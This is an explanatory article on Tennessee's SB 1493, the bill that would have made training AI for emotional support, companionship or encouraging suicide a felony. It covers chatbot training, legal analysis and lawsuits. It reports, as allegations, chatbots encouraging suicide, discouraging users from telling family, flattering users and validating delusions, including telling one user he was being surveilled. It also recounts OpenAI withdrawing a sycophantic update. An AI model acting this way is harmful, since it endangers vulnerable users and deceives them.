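# Tennessee's SB 1493, the bill that would have made some chatbot training a felony

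## How chatbots are trained, and the deaths that led to the bill

Two Republican legislators filed Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493 (SB 1493) and its House version, HB 1455, in December 2025. The original bill would have made it a Class A felony, the highest of the state's lettered felony classes, to knowingly train an AI system to do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide, giving emotional support and simulating a human being. The felony never became law. According to Legilist's bill-tracking page *SB 1493*, the legislature replaced the whole text on April 23, 2026, with an order for a study, which the governor signed on May 22 as Public Chapter 1066. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, must deliver the study by January 31, 2027.

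### From a body of text to a chatbot

The proposed offence applied to training, which a developer mostly does before the public uses the product. ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, which take a stretch of text and compute the probability that each word or word fragment in their vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

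Developers start with pretraining. They collect a large body of text (web pages, books, forum posts, computer code) and have the model predict each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. The model can learn to write consoling or affectionate text this way, even though the procedure doesn't single it out, because the collection includes condolence letters, advice columns, romance novels and long exchanges between lonely people. The developer chooses the text and can filter some of it out, but removing everything consoling or affectionate would probably leave the model with a poor grasp of how people talk.

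Given a question, a pretrained model may well continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning, where people write example conversations and the developer trains the model further on them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. Raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are fitted so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some developers have another AI system do part of the rating, based on written principles.

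Most of a chatbot's usual manner comes from this stage. Suppose a user writes that her dog died this morning and asks what to do. One answer lists the options for burial and cremation. Another expresses sympathy and asks the dog's name before listing the same options. If raters mostly choose the kinder answer across thousands of similar messages, the chatbot acquires a general habit of sympathy, even though no one at the company wrote an instruction to befriend users. A habit of flattery can arise the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become excessively agreeable. The company traced the fault partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The developer hires the raters, writes their guidelines and decides what to reward, but it does not foresee everything that results. TACIR's *Research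 Plan* (2026) for the Tennessee study notes that even developers do not always know exactly how a chatbot will respond to a given message, and that the safeguards they add have proved prone to failure, even when users don't try to work around them.

The operator's instructions also shape a chatbot's behavior. The operator is the company that runs the product, which may be the developer or one of its customers. It writes the system prompt, a text that the software places before every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. The operator can write that the chatbot is a tax assistant and should discuss only tax, or that it is a 24-year-old named Mia who adores the user and remembers his bad days. Writing a system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so engineers would not call it training, but it can make the product a companion, as in the second example.

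Other companies can also change the model itself. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service on their own machines, which lets them set terms and cut off a customer. Others publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can continue the training on, say, a few thousand romantic dialogues, and the original developer can do little to stop them. PPC Land, a marketing-technology news site, pointed out a difficulty with making the bill's crime depend on what a developer knew. The same base model can be used for customer service, creative writing, mental health support or a companion app, and its developer might reasonably claim not to have known which. That defence is much weaker for a company that post-trains its own chatbot and reads the ratings.

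### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that people use, or that a company designs, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. The companies behind Replika and Kindroid openly market them this way. Character.AI, made by the start-up Character Technologies, lets users talk with characters, many of them written by other users. Technically, a companion chatbot adds little to an ordinary language model. A description fixes the character's name, temperament and attachment to the user. A memory feature stores notes from earlier conversations and feeds them back in later ones. Voice and pictures make the character more vivid.

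General assistants have most of these features too, which is how they came to serve the same purpose. ChatGPT has a warm manner from post-training, can speak aloud, can carry details from one conversation to the next, and is available at any hour. Government Technology reported that some people used ChatGPT for advice or work and some also turned to such chatbots for a virtual friend or boyfriend, while Snap and Meta released chatbots inside their own social media apps. The same article described lawmakers struggling to define a companion chatbot. A definition based on marketing leaves out ChatGPT, while one based on what the software can do includes nearly every capable assistant.

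The worry about such products is more about their effect over weeks than about any single reply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later chatbot bill, describes a feedback loop in which an adaptive and sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) chatbot wins a vulnerable user's trust and then reinforces the user's harmful beliefs. Post-training could plausibly cause this, since a model that has learned to please users in single exchanges may keep doing so over a long series of them. Whether this explains any particular death is a separate question, which several families have taken to court.

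### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, found afterwards that he had spent months talking with chatbots modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. Courthouse News' *Georgia lawmakers grapple with AI threats to children* (2025) reports that she told a Georgia Senate committee the conversations often had romantic and sexual undertones. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleges that the service manipulated and groomed her son, and she repeated the accusation at a news conference covered in Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*. Her complaint also accuses the company of programming its chatbots to pass themselves off as a real person, a licensed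 psychotherapist and an adult lover.

Character.AI denied liability and pointed to changes in its product. Government Technology lists safety measures including a tool that shows parents how much time their teenagers spend on the platform, moderation of harmful content, and a feature that directs certain users to a suicide prevention line. In November 2025, shortly before the Tennessee bill appeared, the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

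In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge assumed her allegations were true, as is standard in such rulings, and made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, together with families who had brought similar suits in other states. They did not publish the terms. No jury weighed the evidence before the settlement, so her account remains an allegation.

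Another suit concerned a girl in Colorado. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) identifies her as Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton. Juliana was 13 when she began using AI chatbots, and she died by suicide within a year. Her parents sued Character.AI on September 16, 2025. *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* (Andrews) reports that three parents, a digital safety advocate and a mental health professional appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee the same day, and that all five called for some form of safety testing. The parents included Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose son had used no companion app.

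### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT, a general assistant. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. A news story on the Ohio House of Representatives website, *Ohio lawmakers want AI companies held liable for bot-encouraged suicides*, sets out their main allegations. They say the chatbot became Adam's "closest confidant" and was "drawing him away from his real-life support system". They also allege that it gave him information about methods, offered to write a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his family about his state of mind.

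The family has the chat logs, so the dispute is mainly about context, cause and responsibility, not what ChatGPT wrote. In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It blamed misuse of the product in breach of its terms, said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and accused the family of quoting selectively. But in August, on the day the Raines sued, the company had conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training can degrade over long ones. That admission was about the product in general and does not settle whether better safeguards would have saved Adam.

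More families sued OpenAI in November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a court motion that covers eight suits, five of them over deaths. The people who died were Raine; Lacey, 17; Shamblin, 23; Enneking, 26; and Ceccanti, 48. Three of the five were adults, although public discussion of chatbots and suicide has mostly been about children. The Tennessee felony would have applied whatever the user's age.

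In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one suit alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", and another that it validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate filed the first suit in a California state court in December 2025. Soelberg's estate filed the second about three weeks later, and a judge has allowed it to proceed.

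On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, brought the state suits together under a California procedure that puts similar cases from different counties before one judge. The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine v. OpenAI* among them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen, including the Adams case. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs. Microsoft is also a defendant.

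By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would mean the families have to prove negligence. The families answer that the company made design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, that count as product defects. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as unsettled.

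The newest plaintiff in that group, Charbel Habib of Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026, too late to have influenced the Tennessee bill. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, not including Tennessee, also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### The sponsors

Representative Mary Littleton, a Republican from Dickson, filed the House version on December 11, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1455*. Senator Becky Massey, a Republican from Knoxville, introduced SB 1493 a week later. Massey was elected to the Senate in November 2011. Before that, she spent 25 years as executive director of the Sertoma Center, which provides homes and day services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. She chairs the Senate's transportation committee and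 sits on its health committee. PPC Land infers that her career with vulnerable people shaped the bill, which is plausible, but the inference is the outlet's and not Massey's.

Press reports of the filing do not give either sponsor's reasons for the bill. NewsNation's *Tennessee bill targets AI trained to hurt, manipulate people* connects it to reports of chatbots allegedly persuading people, mainly children, to commit crimes or harm themselves. The article quotes an outside security expert who supports strict punishment, but it does not quote Massey or Littleton. If the sponsors explained their reasons to colleagues, the explanation is most likely in the recordings of committee hearings.

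The evidence linking the deaths to the bill is therefore circumstantial, though fairly strong. The bill's list of conduct closely follows the families' complaints, covering chatbots that encourage suicide or homicide, act as companions, pose as licensed therapists, or urge users to withdraw from family. On November 17, 2025, a month before Massey filed the bill, Paul Hebert, the founder of the AI Recovery Collective, also told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and discouraged him from seeking help, and he brought transcripts. Other Republican legislators cited the deaths too. In *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, Tennessee House Republicans used them to support a different measure, which would keep AI systems from counting as legal persons.

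TACIR gives the same background for the study that replaced the proposed felony. Its plan cites reports of users who allegedly became deluded, grew attached to chatbots, cut themselves off from others, or were encouraged to harm themselves or other people. But when the commission defines the problem to be studied, it states as fact that chatbots sometimes worsen delusions and encourage self-harm or harm to others. The plan also calls for commission staff to interview the bill's sponsors.

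## What the bill said in December 2025

The original Senate Bill 1493 was five pages long and would have added a new part to Title 39 of the state code, which contains most of Tennessee's criminal law. One section of the new part defined terms, the next created the crime, and the last gave people a right to sue. A single sentence with eight possible endings defined the crime. It began, "It is an offense for a person to knowingly train artificial intelligence to", and most of the bill's difficulties come from that phrase.

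### The definitions

The bill defined "artificial intelligence" in two parts. Part (A) covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set, as long as it takes in information about its surroundings, builds a model from it and uses the model to work out options. The wording closely follows the federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Part (A) covered fraud detection and film recommendations as well as chatbots. Part (B) added that the term "includes an artificial intelligence chatbot", although part (A) already covered chatbots. Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property lawyer quoted by PPC Land, found the addition strange.

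The bill then defined "artificial intelligence chatbot" as AI that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive and human-like replies, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The test was what the software can do, whatever its maker says it is for, so the leading general assistants would probably have qualified. Three kinds of product did not count as chatbots:

- a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical assistance;
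- a bot inside a video game that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content;
- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that neither keeps up a relationship nor produces output likely to stir the user's emotions.

Both the definition and the exclusions are nearly word for word those of California's SB 243, an October 2025 law on companion chatbots. The exclusions work in California because the law's duties fall only on operators of a "companion chatbot". Tennessee's drafters kept the exclusions but made the offence apply to training "artificial intelligence", a broader term, and the word "chatbot" does not appear in the list of prohibited aims. A customer service bot that is excluded from the chatbot definition is still a machine-based system under part (A).

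Read literally, the exclusions would not protect an airline that trains a telephone agent to handle refunds in a natural voice. The agent only handles refunds, so it is not a "chatbot". But one of the eight aims was to simulate a human being, including in voice, and the airline has knowingly trained an AI system to do that. The same would apply to a game studio that trains a talking innkeeper or a smart speaker company that trains a lifelike voice.

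A defence lawyer would reply that courts try not to read a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect, and that the exclusions would have no effect unless they took these products out of the crime. A judge might well accept that. The prosecutor would answer that part (A) is clear and that "includes" adds to a definition without narrowing it. It is hard to say who would win, and an airline's lawyers would have had to advise on the question with a long prison sentence at stake.

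Even if a judge accepted the defence's argument, the exclusions are narrow. PPC Land noted that a customer service bot might lose its protection by recommending products or remembering a customer between sessions, because it would no longer be "used only for" customer service. A smart speaker might lose its protection by telling a good joke, since that arguably produces an emotional response. The video game exclusion also mistakenly takes its definition of "sexually explicit content" from a section of federal law that defines a different phrase, "sexually explicit conduct".

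"Person" meant an individual, a for-profit or nonprofit corporation, or another business entity, so a company and the engineers it employs could both have faced charges. The definition set no minimum size and covered a student working alone as well as OpenAI.

### What counted as training

The bill defined "train" as using data and other information to teach an AI system to perceive, interpret and learn from data, so that it can later make decisions based on what people give it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning clearly fit this definition. A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) fits poorly, because the model doesn't learn from it in the sense that seems intended.

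The definition of training also covered developing a large language model if the developer "knows that the model will be used to teach the A.I." Gurevich questioned this clause too, and it does not easily fit how companies build chatbots.

Taken literally, the clause describes one model teaching another, as when a large model writes example conversations for a smaller one to learn from or rates the smaller one's answers. On that reading, it covers the maker of the teaching model but not most developers of base models, whose work becomes part of the chatbot.

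The drafters may have meant "used to teach" more loosely, as "used as the basis of". The clause would then cover every company that builds a language model knowing that it or a customer will turn the model into a chatbot, which is the ordinary business plan across the industry.

The phrase "the A.I." is also ambiguous. It could mean any AI system, or it could mean the particular system that somebody trains toward one of the eight aims, in which case the model's developer would have to know about that system. PPC Land suggested that the clause might cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta if others later used their models for companion apps, even if the companies never intended it. That probably goes too far. The clause required knowledge that the model "will be" used in this way, and meeting that requirement would only have established that the company had trained something. The prosecutor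 would still have had to connect that training with a prohibited aim.

### The eight aims

The bill made it a crime to knowingly train AI to do any of the following:

1. encourage or otherwise support suicide;
2. encourage or otherwise support criminal homicide;
3. provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations;
4. develop an emotional relationship with a person, or otherwise act as a companion;
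5. act as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional, or give information as if it were one;
6. act as a sentient human, or mirror human interaction, so that a person would feel able to form a friendship or other relationship with it;
7. encourage a person to withdraw from family, friends or caregivers, or to give the AI financial account details or other sensitive information;
8. simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice or other mannerisms.

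The bill defined "video game" at some length but left "emotional support" and "companion" undefined. Emotional support could mean a year of nightly conversations with a grieving widower. It could also mean the words "I'm sorry about your dog" at the top of an answer about cremation. The phrase about open-ended conversations does not settle the matter, because "including" makes them one example of emotional support and leaves room for others. "Companion" is just as elastic. The bill's list of exclusions shows that the drafters knew how to mark off ordinary products, but none of that care went into the two terms on which most cases would have depended. (Whether the wording was too vague to be constitutional is a separate question.)

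Criminal statutes that depend on how someone would react often refer to a reasonable person. The bill's rule on friendship instead referred to what "an individual would feel", and some people readily feel that they could befriend almost any kind of chatbot.

A prosecutor would also not have had to show that anyone died, suffered harm or even used the product, because the crime was complete once the model was trained. The offence did not depend on the user being a child. Minors appear only in the section on lawsuits, which let a guardian sue for them. A developer could not have avoided the charge by limiting the product to adults, telling users that they were talking to a machine, or having psychiatrists supervise it. The bill made no exception for research. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a small model to behave badly to test whether their tools detect it. A researcher who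 trained a model to encourage suicide for that purpose would have been covered by the first item on the list, even if the model never left the laboratory.

### What "knowingly" required

The bill relied on the definitions of mental states in Tennessee's criminal code, which FindLaw reproduces in *Tennessee Code Title 39. Criminal Offenses § 39-11-302* (2024). A person acts knowingly with respect to conduct, or to the circumstances around it, when he is aware of the nature of the conduct or that the circumstances exist. To act knowingly with respect to a result, he must be "aware that the conduct is reasonably certain to cause the result".

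"Intentionally" is a stricter standard, which requires that the person have the conduct or result as a "conscious objective or desire". The bill did not require this, so a developer's good motives would have been no defence. "Recklessly" is a looser standard, which covers someone who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it, in a gross departure from ordinary care. A developer who knew only that its chatbot might do something on the list would have been reckless at most, and the bill did not punish recklessness.

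Tennessee courts apply these definitions to each element of a crime separately. In *State of Tennessee v. Charles Hollon* (2023), a man was charged with second-degree murder for supplying fentanyl that killed a user. The Tennessee Court of Criminal Appeals divided the crime into conduct (delivering the substance), circumstances (that it was fentanyl) and result (the death). It held that the state did not have to prove the defendant knew the substance was fentanyl, because the statute named no mental state and recklessness is enough in such cases. The chatbot bill did name a mental state, "knowingly", so the dispute would have been over how much of the sentence that word applied to.

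The phrase "train artificial intelligence to provide emotional support" most naturally describes one kind of conduct, so the developer must be aware that it is training the system to do this. A court might instead treat the chatbot's later behavior as a result of the training. The developer must then be aware that the training is reasonably certain to produce that behavior. The difference matters for side effects. If a company trains a chatbot to be pleasant and is sure that some users will become attached to it, the attachment is a known result, but it may not be what the company was training for.

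A prosecutor might have tried to broaden the crime further by citing the Tennessee Supreme Court's decision in *State of Tennessee v. Jennie Bain Ducker* (2000). Ducker left her two small children locked in a car for more than eight hours, and both died of the heat. She argued that aggravated child abuse required her to have known that the children would be seriously harmed. The court disagreed, holding that "knowingly" applied to how she treated the children. Once the state had proved that she knowingly left them in the car, it only had to show that they were injured. By analogy, a developer who knowingly trained an AI system would be guilty if the system turned out to encourage suicide, even if no one had expected it to.

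The analogy is weak because the child abuse statute described an act and, separately, the resulting injury. The bill includes the eight aims in its description of the act, and "to" ordinarily introduces the training's purpose. The court in *Ducker* also contrasted child abuse with second-degree murder, where the result is the only element and the killer must know about it. Still, the drafters could have ruled out the argument with a few more words.

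### Three invented developers

If a start-up in Nashville licensed a language model, fine-tuned it on 50,000 affectionate dialogues and sold it as a partner who is always there, the bill would apply about as clearly as it could to any case. The model would act as a companion under any reasonable definition of the word, and the company's advertisements and choice of dialogues would show that it knew what it was training the model to do.

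Suppose instead that the start-up does not change the model's parameters. It writes a system prompt describing a loving character, adds a memory feature and sells the result with the same advertisements. Its customers may not notice any difference, and the company still knows exactly what it is making. But it may not have "trained" anything, so its liability depends on the definition of training. If a court held that writing a prompt is not training, the founders would not be guilty of the felony. The supplier of the underlying model might then be the only company whose training could fall under the bill.

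The next developer is a large company with a general assistant. In written guidelines, the company tells raters to prefer, other things being equal, an answer that shows sympathy to someone in distress. It has never advertised the assistant as a friend, and it has trained the assistant to suggest that lonely users call someone they trust. A prosecutor could easily use the guidelines to prove that the company meant the assistant to be sympathetic. Whether that is a crime depends on the meaning of "emotional support". If a kind sentence is enough, the company has committed the crime. If the phrase means something sustained, closer to what a counsellor or a close friend provides, the prosecutor needs better evidence than the guidelines.

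The same company would have been harder to convict over a suicide. Suppose it has trained the assistant to refuse to discuss methods and to give a crisis line number, but knows that these safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations. Being aware of that risk points to recklessness. The prosecutor could reply that at a large enough scale a risk becomes a near certainty. If the safeguards fail in one in a million conversations about suicide, the chance of at least one failure in ten million is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. The company is then reasonably certain that its assistant will at some point say something terrible. But it would answer that it trained the assistant to do the opposite, which is a good defence on the natural reading of the offence. So the bill would have made it easier to convict this company for training its assistant to console people than for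 a conversation in which the assistant encouraged someone to die.

The third developer is a research laboratory that publishes the parameters of a general language model under a licence forbidding its use for romantic companions. A stranger downloads the model and, despite the licence, fine-tunes it into a companion app. The stranger is in the same position as the Nashville start-up. The laboratory's position depends on how the language-model clause is read. If "used to teach" means using one model to train another, the clause doesn't apply, because the stranger altered the laboratory's model rather than using it to train another. If the phrase means "used as the basis of", the laboratory's position depends on what it knew.

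The laboratory knew of no particular companion app. It may have been sure that, among thousands of downloads, someone would build one, and the licence shows that it had considered the possibility. Tennessee's definition of "knowing" does little to settle whether that is enough, because it refers to circumstances that "exist", and a stranger's plan may not exist when the training takes place. Even if a court found the knowledge sufficient, the laboratory could still argue that it trained a general model and had none of the eight aims. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) described an immediate risk for developers of general models, who rarely control how others fine-tune or deploy them. An acquittal seems more likely than a conviction, though it would not be certain.

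The laboratory's legal position changes if the stranger writes to it in advance describing the project and it helps. Tennessee has a separate crime of facilitation, which applies to someone who knows that another person intends to commit a specific felony and knowingly gives substantial assistance. Facilitation is one class below the felony itself.

### The sentence for a Class A felony

A Class A felony carries 15 to 60 years in prison. A jury may add a fine of up to $50,000 for an individual or $350,000 for a corporation, according to WomensLaw's *40-35-111. Authorized sentences; prison terms or fines; reports* (2025). The length of the prison sentence depends largely on the defendant's record. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 40-35-112* (2026) gives 15 to 25 years for Range I, which normally applies to first offenders.

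The Tennessee District Attorneys General Conference's *Sentencing Matrix* (2025), a table that prosecutors use, gives the other sentencing details. A defendant with mitigating factors and no record could receive 13.5 years. One earlier Class A conviction raises the range to 25 to 40 years, so a developer convicted under the bill a second time would have faced at least 25. Range I offenders normally become eligible for release, which is not guaranteed, after serving 30% of their sentence, or 4.5 to 7.5 years for a Class A felony. Tennessee judges can grant probation only on sentences of ten years or less, so some prison time would have been unavoidable.

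A fine of $350,000 would have been trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but an engineer at the same company would have risked at least 15 years in prison. The bill also did not specify whether each round of fine-tuning would be a separate offence, and a company may fine-tune a model dozens of times a year.

The bill would have made the offense a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder. The main form of that crime is "a knowing killing of another" (WomensLaw, *39-13-210. Second degree murder*, 2025). Many people online compared the penalty with that for first-degree murder instead, and the Slashdot user schwit1 put the two in the same category in *Tennessee bill turns building a chatbot into a Class A felony*. First-degree murder is outside the lettered classes, and its penalties are death, life without parole or life imprisonment (WomensLaw, *39-13-202.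 First degree murder*, 2025).

| Offence | What the state must prove | Class | Range for a first offender | Share served before release eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI for a listed aim (proposed) | Knowing training; no victim needed | A | 15–25 years | 30% |
| Second-degree murder (main form) | A knowing killing | A | 15–25 years | 100% |
| Assisted suicide | Supplying the means or joining in a physical act, intending the death | D | 2–4 years | 30% |
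| First-degree murder | A premeditated, intentional killing, or a killing during certain other crimes | None | Life, life without parole, or death | Separate rules |

The comparison with second-degree murder is inexact because the two crimes would have had different release rules. The prosecutors' table lists second-degree murder among the crimes for which an offender must serve the whole sentence, if the offence took place on or after July 1, 2022. The bill did not add its new crime to that group. A first offender could have received 15 years for either crime, but would have been eligible for release after four and a half years if convicted of the new one.

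Assisted suicide is a more awkward comparison, because the deaths described in the families' lawsuits were mostly suicides. Under the statute (FindLaw, 2024), a person must intentionally provide the means of death or take part in a physical act that brings it about. The person must also know that the other intends to die, and must clearly intend that death too. Encouragement in words alone is not enough. A January 2026 bill, *HB 1812* (FastDemocracy, 2026), would have added advising or encouraging suicide to the offence in some circumstances, but a House subcommittee took it off its calendar on February 11.

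If SB 1493 had passed as filed, a first offender who handed a friend a gun, intending the friend to use it for suicide, would have faced two to four years. An engineer who trained a chatbot to comfort that friend would have faced at least 15 years, or 13.5 with mitigation. A legislature can reasonably punish a product that reaches millions of people more heavily than a single act. That reasoning supports a severe penalty for training a chatbot to encourage suicide, but it does little to explain why the bill put training one to comfort people in the same felony class.

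### A lawsuit in numbers

The bill also let any "individual aggrieved by a violation" sue. A guardian, a representative of the estate, another family member or a person the court appointed could sue on behalf of someone who was a minor, incapacitated or dead. The plaintiff did not have to wait for a criminal conviction but had to prove the violation, including that the defendant had acted knowingly. Civil plaintiffs ordinarily have to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so a family might have won with evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

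The bill let a plaintiff recover either actual damages or liquidated damages of $150,000, a fixed sum that requires no proof of the amount lost. Suppose a woman in Memphis spends a year talking to the Nashville start-up's companion, stops seeing her friends, loses her job and later needs treatment. She can prove $20,000 in therapy bills and $40,000 in lost wages, and a jury values her emotional distress at $50,000. Her actual damages total $110,000, so she would choose the liquidated damages.

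She could also seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. The bill referred courts to Tennessee's general punitive damages statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 29-39-104. Punitive damages* (2019). She must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted maliciously, intentionally, fraudulently or recklessly. If the wrongdoer was an employee, she must usually also show that he was a manager, that the company was reckless in hiring or supervising him, or that it approved what he did. The statute limits the award to twice the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. Twice her $150,000 in liquidated damages is $300,000, so the limit is $500,000. (A court might doubt whether liquidated damages are compensatory, which could put the punitive award itself in question but would not change the limit.) If her lawyers' reasonable fees and costs come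 to $200,000, the most she can recover is $850,000.

Actual damages become the better choice when the harm is more serious. Suppose the jury values her distress at $1.2 million. Emotional distress is a noneconomic loss under Tennessee law, according to a dissenting opinion at the Tennessee Supreme Court (2020), and Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 29-39-102* (2026) puts the usual limit on damages for such losses at $750,000. Her $60,000 in bills and wages brings the amount to $810,000. The limit on punitive damages rises to $1.62 million, and with the same legal costs the total reaches $2.63 million.

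A criminal conviction could have raised these figures, because the limit on punitive damages does not apply when the defendant's act leads to a felony conviction and caused the plaintiff's injuries. Every violation of the bill was a felony, so a successful prosecution could have removed the limit in later lawsuits over the same training if the plaintiffs proved that the training had harmed them.

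The limit on punitive damages may not hold in federal court, and an AI company from another state could usually have moved a claim of this size there. In *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Co* (2018), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, held that the limit violates the right to a jury trial. The jury in that case had awarded $3 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had cut to $700,000. In February 2020, the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the separate limit on noneconomic losses and called the Sixth Circuit's reasoning unpersuasive. *Reflections on McClay Part II* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Butler Snow, points out that the state court expressed no opinion on the punitive limit. It also describes a dispute over a Gatlinburg timeshare in which the Tennessee Court of Appeals applied that limit. The woman's $500,000 ceiling might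 therefore have depended on whether a state or federal court heard her case.

The injunction would have mattered more to a large developer than the damages. The bill would have let a court order the defendant to stop operating the AI "until the violative conduct has been corrected" and to retrain it lawfully. Judges could have issued temporary orders before a trial established any violation. The bill did not limit these orders to users in Tennessee. The Nashville start-up could probably have complied by fine-tuning its model on colder dialogues, but this would have left it with little to sell. The laboratory that published its model's parameters could have stopped running its own copy but could not have recalled the other copies.

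The bill was to take effect on July 1, 2026, and apply to conduct on or after that date. Since the offence was training, a company could have finished a companion chatbot on June 30 and kept selling it without committing the new crime. But developers often fine-tune their models, partly to fix safety problems. A company that retrained an old companion chatbot to handle talk of suicide better would have risked the felony if it kept the chatbot a companion.

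## What supporters and critics said, December 2025 to February 2026

Most of the public argument over SB 1493 took place on social media in the last two weeks of December 2025. The longest critique, an article in the National Law Review, appeared on February 11, 2026. Supporters tended to defend the bill's purpose, while critics tended to attack its wording, so the two sides seldom answered each other.

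### Paul Hebert's case for the bill

The most detailed public defence came from Paul Hebert, who lives near Nashville and worked as a webmaster during the dot-com boom. AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025), a press release from three days before Senator Massey introduced the bill, announced his peer-support group for people harmed by chatbots. He calls chatbots "statistical sentence completers optimized for engagement".

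Hebert tells his story in *A Disturbing AI Story Big Tech Never Wants You to Hear* (2026), an interview on the podcast A Beginner's Guide to AI. In March 2025 he was using ChatGPT to sort files and build a spreadsheet for a case against Amazon, and it kept losing his data. He asked why. According to its replies, OpenAI's system had classed him as a threat, partly because he is autistic, has ADHD and kept rephrasing his questions, and the company had been watching him for two weeks. When he asked if he was in danger, ChatGPT advised him to wipe his devices, close the blinds, stay indoors and have his family call every hour to check that he was lucid. A pizzeria then gave his order to somebody else, and the chatbot described this as intimidation by OpenAI. Hebert says he wrote to the company about 100 times and never got a real answer, which he took as confirmation of ChatGPT's claims.

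He blames what he calls a "Validation Feedback Loop", in which a chatbot imitates empathy to keep people using it and so confirms whatever they already fear. In a post supporting SB 1493, quoted by PPC Land, he wrote that when a company's design keeps people engaged through a crisis, "that's not a bug, it is their business model". On the podcast, he objected to the follow-up question that ChatGPT adds to a finished answer. He also reasoned that because his eight-hour sessions must have cost OpenAI more than the $20 a month he paid, the company must have wanted his data.

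The reasoning about data is guesswork, since any flat subscription loses money on its heaviest users. The broader complaint about engagement is better supported. OpenAI attributed the flattery in its April 2025 update partly to a reward based on users' approval. *ChatGPT will see you now*, a December 2025 article in Advocate Magazine, a journal for plaintiffs' lawyers, also argues that ChatGPT is designed to hold users' attention and not to provide care. The journal's readers earn their living by bringing lawsuits over such claims. A California State Assembly analysis of a later bill reports that mental health practitioners have seen cases in which companion chatbots appeared to make people worse. OpenAI answered in August 2025 that it does not measure success by time spent and cares more about whether users got what they came for.

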